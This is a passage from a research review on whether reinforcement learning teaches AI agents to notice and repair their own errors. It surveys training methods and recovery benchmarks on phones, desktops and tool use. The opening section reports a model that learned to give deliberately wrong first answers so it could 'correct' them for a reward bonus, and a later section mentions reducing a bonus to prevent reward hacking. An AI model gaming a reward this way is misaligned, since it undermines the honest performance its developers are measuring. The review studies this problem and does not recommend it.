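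Another experiment used a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.75 for being right both times. After about 200 steps, the model began to give wrong first answers on purpose. In one geometry problem, it calculated that the length was 10, which was option B, but gave D as its first answer and then "corrected" it to B. SCoRe's bonus created the same incentive but led to little sign of this problem.

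Octopus uses the same reward but splits the training into two stages:

1. The first stage updates the model only on its second answers and penalises changes in its first ones. The model therefore can't learn to plant errors.
2. The second stage also trains first answers, but only in attempts where both answers are right or both are wrong. If it included attempts that go from wrong to right, the reward for the correction would also reinforce the wrong first answer.

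Octopus raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 62.2 to 71.7. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 70.7 with 16 new attempts per question and no special treatment of corrections, so most of the gain did not depend on learning to correct, though Octopus took 28% less time per training step. Octopus scored 67.4 without recombination and 68.6 with random recombination. The lower score with random recombination suggests that the added corrections helped, but the random version also lacked the even balance of right and wrong endings.

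On MMStar, one of the benchmarks, the trained model's second answers were more accurate than its first. Ding and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers the model corrected and how many right answers it changed to wrong ones.

### Revising after a look at the result

In July 2026, Tang and colleagues tested how a model revises its answers over several turns in two tasks. In the first, the model points to an item in a picture of a table by giving pixel coordinates. The environment draws a red dot there and returns a small crop of the image centred on the dot. The model can then point again or finish. In the second, the model proposes a whole path through a FrozenLake maze and sees that path drawn on the map. A wrong proposal does no damage in either task.

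Without training, the models made little use of this feedback. When prompted to reflect on the table task, Qwen2.5-VL-3B repeated its earlier predictions in 77.3% of attempts. Tang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on examples that began with a wrong proposal and ended with a right one. Then they applied reinforcement learning with three additions, a combination they call VRRL.

The first addition picks a turn at random in each attempt and updates the model only on that turn and later ones, masking the earlier turns. In an attempt of T turns, the update includes turn t with probability t/T, so in a four-turn attempt it includes the first turn a quarter of the time and always includes the last. A wrong first proposal that the model later corrects still gets some reinforcement, but much less than the correction.

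Much as ReTerm did, VRRL also starts a third of its training attempts from stored states, most of them earlier failures. About 30% of the stored states are correct, so the model practises stopping as well as revising. Finally, a reward for getting closer to the target gives partial credit when the final answer is wrong.

The table shows results on mazes larger than those used in training. The share of first paths that were correct equals the final accuracy minus the gain from revision.

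| Model and training | First path right (%) | Gain from revision (points) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, examples only | 23.1 | 2.8 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, examples, then outcome reward | 26.0 | 0.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, examples, then VRRL | 25.6 | 13.6 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, examples only | 29.8 | 11.0 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, examples, then outcome reward | 36.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 |
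| Qwen3-VL-4B, examples, then VRRL | 29.2 | 23.0 | 52.2 |

Training with only an outcome reward eliminated the revision that the models had learned from examples. Both models proposed one path and stopped. This probably happened because revision had barely helped on mazes of the size used in training, adding 0.1 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger. The reward therefore did little to preserve revision, which the models would need later on harder mazes.

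VRRL improved revision. The smaller model's first paths were about as good as with the outcome reward, so nearly all of VRRL's advantage came from later turns. The model repaired a net 18% of its wrong first paths, compared with 4% after training on the examples alone. On mazes of the training size, however, its share of correct first paths fell from 81.1% to 77.9%. The maze reward included a bonus for successful revision, which may have made good first answers less important. Tang and colleagues reduced this bonus for Qwen3-VL-4B to prevent reward hacking.

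They also tested the additions separately. On unfamiliar tables and charts, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 40.0% with only an outcome reward and 45.7% with all three additions. Starting from stored failures alone raised the score to 42.6%, but that model stopped after pointing once, so its gain came from better first answers, even though the method was meant to teach recovery.

None of these tests removed or swapped the crop, so the evidence that the model uses it is indirect. VRRL's accuracy rises over successive turns, and it takes more turns on unfamiliar images, which is consistent with the model checking where its dot landed. But the original image also stays in its input, so the model could be improving by looking at that again. If accuracy rose just as much with a crop from the wrong place, the crop would not be guiding the correction.

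### Trial and error supplied by examples

In Lai and colleagues' visual-search paper (ICLR 2026), the agent has more freedom to explore. At each turn, it selects a region of the photograph or of an earlier crop and receives that region as a new image. It can freely return to any earlier view.

Its fine-tuning examples already contained trial and error and self-reflection. The researchers wrote six demonstrations by hand. In one, the agent looks for the number 207784 on the front of an abandoned truck, finds no number plate, writes "Did the bounding box focus on an incorrect region?" and moves on to other parts of the photograph. The researchers then had an existing model imitate the demonstrations on new questions, with instructions to explain how an unsuccessful region differed from the right one. They kept about 6,000 trajectories that ended in a right answer.

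They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, first on these examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows the results of leaving out one part of the training at a time. These runs used a cap of 1 million pixels.

| Training | Accuracy on hardest questions | Average turns in correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.4% | 5.5 |
| No fine-tuning examples | 25.4% | 1.0 |
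| No hard questions in reinforcement learning | 35.8% | 4.8 |
| Unfinished attempts penalised | 32.2% | 3.0 |

Reinforcement learning did not produce a searching agent without the examples, and even with them its effect depended on how it treated long attempts. Training allowed six turns, and at first more than 20% of attempts ran out of turns or context space. Standard GRPO gives these attempts no reward, which teaches the agent to answer early. Lai and colleagues instead left them out of the update. In tests, the resulting agent searched well beyond six turns, and its accuracy kept rising as they raised the limit to 32.

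Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have preserved and extended a pattern that came from the examples. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the examples, so it is unknown how much reinforcement learning contributed. It is also unclear how much of the longer search is correction, since searching normally involves looking in some empty places.

### Guiding what the agent writes about the image

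Reasoning can also deteriorate under an outcome reward. Wei and colleagues trained LLaVA models on a card game in which the agent sees four cards and builds a formula equal to 24, adding one number or operator at a time. As training continued, the agent wrote "I should append '10' to the current formula" for quite different cards and formulas. They call this thought collapse, and it resembles the fixed phrases in RAGEN. Neither a larger model nor twice as much training prevented it. It rarely occurred in simpler card games that took fewer moves.

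In their remedy, Guided Thought Reinforcement, a corrector (GPT-4o) checks at every training step whether the agent has read the cards correctly and reasoned soundly, and rewrites the reasoning where necessary. It can also run a program that finds valid formulas. The agent learns to imitate the rewritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning trains its actions.

The agent's success rate reached 17.5%, compared with 2.5% for reinforcement learning without the corrector and 11.0% for imitating the corrected reasoning without reinforcement learning. When the researchers gradually reduced the weight on imitation, performance stayed lower and the collapse sometimes returned, so the agent had not learned to keep its reasoning sound without help.

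The method is poor evidence of self-correction because GPT-4o makes the corrections and the card game doesn't let the agent remove a wrong number. Wei and colleagues also ended training attempts once the formula could no longer reach 24, so the agent got no practice at recovering from such mistakes. Its higher success rate comes from making fewer of them.

In VAGEN, the agent describes the current state and predicts the next one before each action. A language model helps compare both with the environment's true state, and the agent earns extra reward for accuracy. This targets perception directly, without another model rewriting the agent's reasoning.

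Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on five kinds of task, including Sokoban, navigation and robot arm control. The overall score was 0.67 with free-form reasoning and 0.76 when the model was required to write the descriptions. It rose to 0.82 when training also rewarded accurate descriptions and assigned credit turn by turn.

How agents described the state also affected their success. In Sokoban, agents succeeded 61% of the time when they described it in ordinary language and 28% when they had to give coordinates. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's difficulty in reading positions from the image. In the robot-arm task, where the prompt listed the objects' positions, coordinates worked slightly better than ordinary language.

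Comparing its prediction with the next image could help an agent notice mistakes, but VAGEN doesn't reward that comparison, and its success rates don't measure recovery from mistakes. The descriptions can also become less informative with training, as some agents learned to write generic ones that satisfied the judge but showed little understanding of the particular state.

### A long wave of runtime errors

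*EmbodyAgent* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a case in which outcome-based training apparently reinforced mistakes along with their corrections. The agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, controls a simulated robot arm by writing short Python programs. It receives a new image only when its program requests one, so it can see a mistake only if it chooses to look.

The untrained model failed all 100 test attempts because its output had the wrong format. Fine-tuning on 100 successful episodes from a stronger model brought it to 14 successes, and reinforcement learning brought it to 84. The score of 84 is slightly inflated because the researchers used the same 100 tests to choose the best checkpoint.

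In rounds 11 to 20 of reinforcement learning, fewer than five test attempts in 100 ended in the runtime-error category. The number began to rise sharply in round 21 and stayed between 63 and 69 from round 24 to round 32. Success kept rising for the first few rounds of this increase, which hid the problem, and then fell from 40 to 34.

Dai and colleagues explain the wave as a feedback loop. When the agent succeeds after several crashes, training reinforces the faulty programs too. Crashes then become more common, so the agent more often writes programs from histories full of error messages, and these histories lead to further crashes.

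The reward already included a penalty of 0.05 for each program that crashed, but this was often too small to matter. In a group of eight attempts with two clean successes, one success after three crashes, and five failures without crashes, the clean successes get an advantage of about +1.30 and the success with crashes gets about +1.00, so training still reinforces the crashes. If the attempt with crashes is the group's only success, the penalty has no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that attempt the same advantage, about +2.47, as a clean success would have had.

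By round 64, runtime errors had fallen to 14 in 100. Dai and colleagues credit the penalty and several safeguards, such as ending a training attempt after four crashes. But all of these had been in place since round 1 and had not prevented the wave of errors. Dai and colleagues did not run the training without the penalty and safeguards, so it is unknown why the wave ended.

The final agent used a median of 11 model calls per test attempt, down from 36 after fine-tuning, so it did not succeed by making more rounds of corrections. In 13 of its 16 failures, it used all 150 calls it was allowed.

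### What emerged and what the examples supplied

Lai and colleagues' run without fine-tuning examples is the clearest test in these experiments of whether correction can emerge. The model did not use trial and error at the start, and training with an outcome reward did not produce it. This result may be specific to the model, which rarely took more than one look and so had few longer searches to reinforce.

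An outcome reward did not reliably strengthen self-correction that models had already learned from examples. It eliminated revision in Tang and colleagues' mazes and left Ding and colleagues' second answers no better than the first. Both groups got more correction only after they changed the reward and the training updates to favour it. VRRL is the best evidence of amplification, because Tang and colleagues measured the gain from revision before and after reinforcement learning. It does not show emergence, because the examples demonstrated revision and the training rewarded improvement between turns.

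VAGEN and EmbodyAgent do not establish whether reinforcement learning produces self-correction. VAGEN's judge scores descriptions rather than repairs, so any improvement in recovery could be emergent, but nobody measured whether recovery improved. EmbodyAgent's fine-tuning episodes only had to end in success, so they may have included the stronger model's repairs.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues, whose text-based agent acted better after mistakes when trained with only an outcome reward. Both studies used FrozenLake, but with different rules. Zhu and colleagues' agent moves one square at a time and must continue from wherever a mistake leaves it, while Tang and colleagues' model can submit a wrong path and stop. The freedom to stop may therefore explain the difference in results better than vision does. Training a vision-language agent on the step-by-step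 version, once with images and once with text descriptions of the same positions, would help separate the two explanations.

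## Tests that place an agent in a failed state

An agent's success rate depends on both how often it makes mistakes and how often it repairs them. Suppose one agent makes an error on 40% of tasks and never recovers, while another makes an error on 80% and recovers half the time. If every attempt succeeds unless it contains an unrepaired error, both agents complete 60% of tasks, so a test that starts every attempt from scratch would give them the same score.

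Researchers can measure recovery more directly by starting agents just after an error. Zhu and colleagues did this to show that one model acted better after errors once it had been trained with reinforcement learning. Other groups have built larger tests that put many agents in the same failed states. *Recovery-Bench*, an early example from 2025, gives agents the environment left by a failed attempt at a command-line task, along with the record of that attempt. GPT-5 did relatively poorly on fresh tasks but improved markedly on these. Letta (2025), which developed the benchmark, found that both damage to the environment and errors in the inherited record made the tasks difficult.

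### Replaying an attempt up to its first error

*AndroidFlux* (October 2026) applies this idea to agents that operate phones. It uses AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on a simulated Android phone, where a program checks whether the agent completed the task. The procedure has four steps:

1. Let an agent attempt a task, and record its actions and screens.
2. Find the first error, meaning the earliest action that fails to advance the task. Later actions start from a situation that the error has already affected, so they count as attempts at recovery.
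3. Restart the task and repeat the recorded actions up to a chosen checkpoint.
4. Hand the phone to the agent under test, with a history of the earlier steps, and let it continue.

Repeating the same actions doesn't always lead to the same state. For example, some Android menus list recently used apps first, so an icon may have moved since the original attempt. In 15 of the 80 cases that people labelled, the researchers had to rebuild the error state by hand and save a snapshot of it.

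The history could also reveal the error, so the researchers rewrote each earlier step as a short, neutral description of what the agent did, without its reasons, and discarded any description that mentioned a mistake. The new agent reads these steps as its own and gets no warning that anything is wrong. It has to notice the error itself, which ReTerm's recovery attempts did not require.

The main checkpoints are just before and just after the first error. Two more come one action later. One follows the first action of a recovery attempt that eventually succeeded, and the other follows the first action of an attempt that eventually failed.

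To find the errors, experts reviewed 672 attempts by six agents and selected the 80 cases. Gemini Flash 3.0 then labelled a larger set of 312 cases from 21 agents. According to human labels, 90.8% of the steps this automatic method flagged were real errors, but it found only 50.8% of all errors. The researchers accepted the misses because a false alarm would start the test in the wrong place. A miss can also do this, because if the method overlooks an agent's first error and flags its second, the history before the flagged step already contains a mistake.

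An agent scores a success only if it completes the whole task, so the scores understate how often agents repair errors.

### How recovery relates to ordinary success

The table shows success rates for some of the agents. The first two columns cover all 80 tasks in the human-labelled set, and the last two cover the 65 cases that the researchers could restore by repeating actions.

| Agent | From scratch | After the error | Just before the error (65 cases) | Just after the error (65 cases) |
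|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-32B | 53.8% | 26.3% | 35.4% | 21.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 46.3% | 30.0% | 41.5% | 24.6% |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 40.0% | 27.5% | 29.2% | 24.6% |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 in MobileRun | 78.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% | 64.6% |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 51.3% | 53.8% | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.8% | 45.0% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

GUI-Owl-32B did slightly better than Gemini Flash 3.8 on tasks started from scratch but recovered from errors only half as often. The researchers conclude that recovery correlates only partly with ordinary success. Across the 34 agents with both scores, the correlation is fairly high, about 0.8, mainly because poor agents do badly at both. Among capable agents, success from scratch is a much worse predictor of recovery. The eleven agents that completed between 40 and 50 of the 80 tasks from scratch completed between 21 and 43 after an error. Chance alone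 is unlikely to explain that range, since repeated runs of the same agent differed by at most seven tasks.

GPT-5.6 Terra may have scored higher after an error because it took over partway and inherited correct steps that it would have got wrong itself, rather than because the error helped it. Comparing the checkpoints just before and just after the error avoids this problem, because the two histories differ by a single action. That action lowered GUI-Owl-7B's success rate by 17 percentage points, while Gemini Flash 3.8 succeeded in only one fewer case out of 65.

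MobileRun, a framework that makes the model reassess the situation and replan, raised Gemini Flash 3.0's score by 40 points when the model started after an error and by 39 points when it started from scratch. The framework therefore improved the agent in general rather than its recovery specifically.

The help an agent needs after an error also seems to depend on when the error happened. When at most three steps came before the error, starting just before it instead of just after it raised success by 8.8 points, while a good next action was no more useful than a bad one. When at least seven steps came before the error, starting earlier added 3.4 points and a good next action added 5.9. By that stage, the agents apparently had more trouble working out what to do next, possibly because they had a longer history to interpret.

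### Whether reasoning helps

Some models can either reason in writing before each action or act directly. In the human-labelled set, written reasoning was associated with much worse recovery in some models and much better recovery in others.

| Model | Recovery without reasoning | Recovery with reasoning | From scratch without reasoning | From scratch with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30.0% | 17.5% | 36.3% | 11.3% |
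| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.8% | 16.3% | 41.3% | 22.5% |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 41.3% | 27.5% | – | 40.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 32.5% | 37.5% | 56.3% | 62.5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 40.0% | 30.0% | 56.3% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.5% | 45.0% | – | 38.8% |

The researchers attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. They say GUI-Owl-1.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra learned to reason this way on tasks with graphical interfaces, while the other models they compared learned to reason elsewhere. On this view, reasoning helps an agent recover only if it was trained to reason in the same kind of environment.

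The models compared differ in many ways, and some results don't fit the explanation. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which the researchers left out of their main comparison of reasoning, belongs to the same family as the 32-billion-parameter model, and its reasoning version recovered less often. In the other direction, Qwen3.8-27B, which they class as general-purpose, rose from 28.2% to 37.8% on the automatically labelled cases when it reasoned. They also class GPT-5.6 Terra as general-purpose in their main table.

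The Qwen3-VL result compares two separately trained models, because Alibaba released the reasoning and non-reasoning versions separately. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B scored 12.5 points lower than the non-reasoning version when starting after an error, and 25 points lower when starting from scratch. Since it was a worse phone agent overall, its lower recovery score is weak evidence about how reasoning affects recovery. A proper test would take one model before and after reinforcement learning on interface tasks and start each version from the same checkpoints, with and without reasoning.

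In a smaller experiment that kept the starting model fixed, *AndroidFlux* trained Qwen3-VL-4B on recorded states with a form of GRPO. The model proposed several actions for each state, and a separate reward model scored these actions, which were never executed. Training only on states just after an error raised recovery from 21.5% to 30.8% but lowered from-scratch success from 20.0% to 18.5%. Training on ordinary interface data instead lowered recovery to 16.9%. Training on a mixture of the two, with some states from just before the error, raised recovery to 26.2% and from-scratch success to 27.7%.

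This is better evidence that a step reward can improve recovery and that the choice of training states matters. But the best recovery result is about six extra successes in 65 cases. It is also unclear what the model learned from the reward, because in a separate test the same reward model picked the better of two recovery actions 49% of the time, no better than chance. The reward model may still have penalised plainly useless actions, such as repeating a tap that had already failed.

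### Restoring an earlier state

Bang and colleagues count only the restoration of an earlier state as recovery, and they built the ReTRACE framework (October 2026) to test for it. They collected successful attempts by each agent and kept those whose recorded actions succeeded again in three replays. They then replayed each attempt up to a chosen step and told a copy of the same model to take the task off course. The agent under test had a limited number of steps to recover, after which the researchers replayed the rest of the original actions. Restoration counted as successful only if those actions completed the task and the restored screen was almost identical to the original.

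When the agents simply continued with their task, they rarely ended in the earlier state. The table gives average restoration rates on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a Linux desktop.

| Agent | At most 2 steps | At most 5 steps | At most 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
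| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Spontaneous restoration was therefore nearly absent in EvoCUA-32B but not in every agent. The rates for the three strongest restorers fell when they had more time, which suggests that the test measures more than the ability to undo damage. The rates probably fell because an agent with steps to spare undoes the error and then continues the task, so it ends past the target state. Replaying the original actions from there may repeat work it has already done.

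Bang and colleagues then gave the agents a screenshot of the earlier state and asked them to restore it. This raised the restoration rate by an average of 17.9 points across Linux and Windows. The agents can often restore a state but don't do so as part of an ordinary task. They learned from the request that they needed to go back and where to go, so the gain doesn't show that they could have detected the error.

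The gains were smaller for agents specialised in computer use. In one set of Linux tests with different settings, EvoCUA-32B restored at most 4.4% of states one step back even when asked, though it restored 14% to 20% on Windows. Bang and colleagues suggest that extensive training on trajectories that only move forward has weakened these agents' ability to go back. This is plausible, but they did not test the agents before their specialised training. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the other specialised agent, restored 27% to 32% in the same Linux tests, so the weakness may be peculiar to EvoCUA-32B.

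Restoring a state badly can make matters worse. With an error detector and a restoration stage added to full OSWorld attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate went from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Both changes are small compared with the variation between runs. In one failure, a terminal window still covered the restored screen, and the agent carried on as if the font menu behind it were visible.

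### Whether forward repair should count

ReTRACE's scoring is reasonable for testing restoration but too strict for testing self-correction. An agent that types the wrong search term can replace it and continue. It has no reason to clear the box first and pause at the empty page, but ReTRACE would count the direct correction as a failure to restore. Restoration still matters for errors that do lasting damage, such as overwriting a file.

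Bang and colleagues report that returning to an earlier good state is more efficient than starting again. They took 83 OSWorld tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and let it resume from various points before the error. It succeeded more often this way than after a full restart, especially when it had only a few tries. They did not include attempts that continued from the error, so this experiment can't show that going back works better than fixing the error and carrying on.

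The *AndroidFlux* checkpoints do allow that comparison. Starting just before the error gained agents 3.4 to 8.8 points on average, depending on how early the error came. Those figures assume a perfect return that uses none of the agent's steps and removes the mistake from its history. An agent that had to restore the state itself would probably gain less, so forward repair seems sensible for many errors on a phone.

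A fairer test would accept either route and check separately for unwanted changes. It should also exclude states from which success is impossible. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a way to check this for agents that fix software. The method replays an attempt one step at a time, applies a known correct repair after each step, and reruns the tests. If the known repair no longer works, an agent's failure from that point is weak evidence about its ability to recover. The check can wrongly suggest that recovery is impossible, since a different repair might still work. In 13 of the 65 cases replayed in *AndroidFlux*, none of the 27 agents that supplied recovery attempts succeeded. A similar check could help show whether those cases were impossible or just hard.

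### Noticing an error and fixing it

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an agent notices an error separately from whether it can fix it. A success rate alone doesn't show which of these a failed agent couldn't do. The paper's benchmark, GUI-RobustEval (May 2026), has 1,216 cases built from real errors by 12 agents on OSWorld. Experts found the action that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. The agent under test takes over at a chosen depth, which is the number of steps the original agent took after the wrong action.

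A vision-language model judged from the agent's first output whether the agent had recognised the error. The table compares how often the agent recognised it (the awareness rate) with how often the agent recovered and completed the task.

| Agent | Recognised the error | Completed the task, depth 1 | Completed the task, depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 37.2% | 25.9% |
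| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0% | 34.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6% | 44.2% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 33.9% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9% | 15.6% | 10.4% |

GPT-5.1 recognised about a third of the errors with or without Jedi-7B, a model that handles the details of clicking, but it completed more than twice as many tasks with Jedi-7B. Much of its trouble was therefore in carrying out actions, and a low recovery rate alone would have understated its ability to correct errors.

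Bu and colleagues describe awareness of an error as a prerequisite for recovery. But GUI-Owl-7B completed tasks more often than it showed awareness of errors, so it must have recovered from some errors without recognising them in its first output. It may have noticed them later, or the ordinary next step may have been enough to recover.

Success fell with depth for every agent in the table. At greater depths, the environment is usually further from the goal and the history contains more misguided steps. The paper describes depth 0 both as the point just after the wrong action and as an error-free start, so comparisons from depth 1 onwards are safer.

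Recognition is easier to examine when the agent has to write a diagnosis. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, September 2026) tests this with agents that call several tools at once. Such an agent keeps a plan of which calls depend on others. One wrong result can spoil every later call that uses it, while unrelated calls remain sound. The benchmark has 10,626 cases with simulated tools. Some contain errors from real attempts, and others contain errors the researchers inserted. In the harder cases, errors have spread over several rounds or new ones have appeared.

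At each test, the agent explains what went wrong and writes a new plan. A language model scores the explanation and most aspects of the plan, while a program measures how many rounds the new plan takes to finish. On the easier cases, GPT-5.2 scored 81.8 out of 100 for diagnosis but 41.2 for replanning, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.9 and 55.2. Yet when the agents continued with their new plans, every model completed about 89% to 95% of tasks.

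Guan and colleagues take this gap as evidence that successful agents can still recover inefficiently. The replanning score penalises wasted rounds and unnecessary changes, so a low score doesn't mean the repair failed. The high completion rates could also mean that many of the errors did little to stop agents from finishing tasks in a simulated environment. The scores for each type of error are more useful. GPT-4o-mini scored 57.9 for diagnosing a missing parameter and 31.9 for diagnosing a redundant call, which does no visible damage. DeepSeek-V4-flash also found redundant calls the hardest to diagnose. The prompt tells agents to reflect, so these scores don't measure how often they would look for such errors unprompted.

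### Counting the cost of recovery

Most recovery rates treat a quick repair and a long struggle alike. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a measure that includes cost, called Expected Recovery Regret (ERR):

ERR(π) = E[L(π) − L(π*)]

L is an agent's expected loss. It adds up unresolved tool failures and a penalty for the text the agent processes and writes, and gives later steps less weight. π is the agent's recovery strategy, π* is the best possible strategy, and E is an average over random tool faults. An ERR of zero means no agent could have done better.

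Nobody knows the best possible way to recover, so the researchers estimate ERR from the success rate, RR, and the cost, C, scaled from 0 to 1:

ES = RR / (1 + λC)

estimated ERR = (1 − ES) / (1 − γ)

They set λ, the weight on cost, to 0.5 and γ, the discount factor, to 0.9. With a success rate of 80% and a cost of 0.2, the efficiency score ES is 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73, and the estimated ERR is about 2.7. If the cost doubles, ERR rises to about 3.3 even though the agent succeeds just as often.

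In tests on open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the estimates came within 5% of the observed regret. However, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu calculated the observed regret by replacing π* with the best method they had tested, and they acknowledge that this shared reference could account for part of the close match. The best method should then have a regret of zero, which is hard to reconcile with the lowest average in their comparison of methods, 1.87. Including cost is useful, but these results don't establish a law of recovery. RR also counts completed tasks rather than repaired errors, so it has the same limitation as the success rate in *AndroidFlux*.

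### Injected, inherited and own errors

In these tests, an experimenter can inject an error, give the agent an error that another agent made, or return the agent to one of its own errors.

| Test | Source of the errors | What counts as recovery |
|---|---|---|
| *AndroidFlux* | Mostly inherited, some own | Completing the task |
| ReTRACE (Bang and colleagues) | Injected by a copy of the agent's model | Restoring the earlier state |
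| GUI-RobustEval (Bu and colleagues) | Real errors from 12 agents, mostly inherited | Completing the task, with awareness scored separately |
| ParaRecover (Guan and colleagues) | Real and injected | Scores for the plan, diagnosis and replanning, plus task completion |
| ERR (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu) | Mostly injected tool faults | Completing the task at low cost |

Injected errors are easy to control, but they don't come from a mistaken belief held by the agent. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), hardware faults corrupted the output of the agent's own model. Agents recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of the resulting malformed tool calls. Some noticed that the intended change hadn't happened, and others compared their call with the tool's specification. The faulty calls didn't come from misunderstanding the task, and neither do ReTRACE's errors, since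 its copied agent goes wrong on purpose.

Inherited errors come from real misunderstandings, though the new agent may not share them. They can still be useful for training. Bu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100,000 example steps, a tenth of which involved reflecting on errors. The model recovered in 11.5% of cases when those errors came from people and in 19.5% when they came from other agents. This was supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, but it supports the idea that training errors should resemble those an agent will meet.

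Overall, the six source agents in *AndroidFlux* repaired their own errors about as often (16 of 65 errors, 25%) as one another's (83 of 325 attempts, 26%). Recovery depended far more on which agent had made the error than on whether the same agent was repairing it. Each of the six recovered from between 41% and 82% of Gemini Flash 3.0's errors, but from at most 10% of Qwen3-VL-2B's. Half of Qwen3-VL-2B's errors took the task in the wrong direction, which is harder to repair than a botched tap that the agent can repeat.

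However, the researchers removed the original reasoning from every history, which may have made an agent's own errors easier to repair. Rerunning the same 65 cases with that reasoning left in would show whether it keeps the agent from recovering.

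## Annotated records of agents' own errors

Tests that start from a prepared failure change something about the error, such as who made it or how the history describes it. Researchers can avoid this by annotating records of ordinary attempts to show where each error began and whether the agent repaired it. The errors are the agent's own, and the reasoning that led to them is still in the history. But researchers can't control which errors each agent faces, and they usually already know how the attempt ended when they judge an error.

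### How annotators label an error

Duan and colleagues built ReInBench (October 2026) from 1,259 existing trajectories. Of these, 986 came from agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 on desktop tasks from OSWorld, and 273 came from an agent using GPT-5 on web tasks. Annotators found 1,403 errors and marked the onset of each, any visible recognition and any recovery. For each error, they also wrote a recovery criterion describing what would have to be visible for it to count as repaired. In the flight search, the criterion could be that the airline's site is open again.

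Writing a criterion for each error makes the judgement easier to check, because a second person can look for the same thing on the screen. But the judgement still isn't independent of what happened, because the annotators could see the whole trajectory and choose a criterion that suited the repair.

Two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, annotated the trajectories separately. Three researchers then checked every annotation without seeing one another's judgements. When the models disagreed or a researcher found a case ambiguous, the three researchers reread the whole trajectory and settled the labels by discussion.

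The procedure is careful, but the reviewers could see the models' labels and explanations, which may have influenced them. Errors that both models missed may also never have reached the reviewers. Duan and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers agreed before discussion, so it is hard to know how much the labels depend on who assigned them.

### How often and how quickly agents recovered

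The agents repaired about half of their errors. The table also counts the repairs that followed a visible sign of recognition.

| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 | 1,403 |
| Repaired | 659 (54.8%) | 66 (32.8%) | 725 (51.7%) |
| Repaired after visible recognition | 509 (42.3%) | 44 (21.9%) | 553 (39.4%) |

Two researchers could therefore use the same labels and report recovery rates of 51.7% and 39.4%. The higher figure better indicates how often errors go away without help. The lower one is closer to self-correction, in the sense of responding to an error, but it excludes agents that noticed and fixed a mistake without showing that they had noticed it. If two papers used different definitions, a difference of 12 percentage points between their agents could come from the definitions alone.

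The gap between desktop and Web tasks is also hard to interpret, because different agents and models performed the two sets of tasks. The Web records also lack screenshots, so annotators had to confirm repairs from text feedback and data about the page elements the agent selected, and they may have missed some.

Most repairs were quick. The median repair came two steps after the error began on desktop tasks and three steps after on Web tasks, although the longest took 78 and 48 steps. When agents visibly recognised an error, they usually did so about one step after making it, but the time they then took to fix it varied more. These timings cover only errors that the agents eventually repaired. Duan and colleagues don't say how many of the 678 unrepaired errors the agents had recognised, so the results don't show how often recognition leads to repair.

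On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 60.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 45.6%. The order was the same on the tasks where all three made errors. But Kimi K2.5 made the fewest errors, about 0.8 per attempt, compared with 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It therefore left slightly fewer errors unrepaired per attempt than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did (0.31 compared with 0.35).

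Agents may also learn from a repair within the same attempt. After repairing one error, they recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest the first repair gives the agent something to reuse. It is equally possible that an agent that repaired one typing mistake was already good at repairing typing mistakes. Restarting the agent just before its second mistake, with the first mistake and its repair removed from the history, would distinguish between the two explanations.

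### Recovery and finishing the task

Agents made at least one error in 727 attempts. They completed the task in 60.0% of the attempts where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some, and 20.6% where they repaired none.

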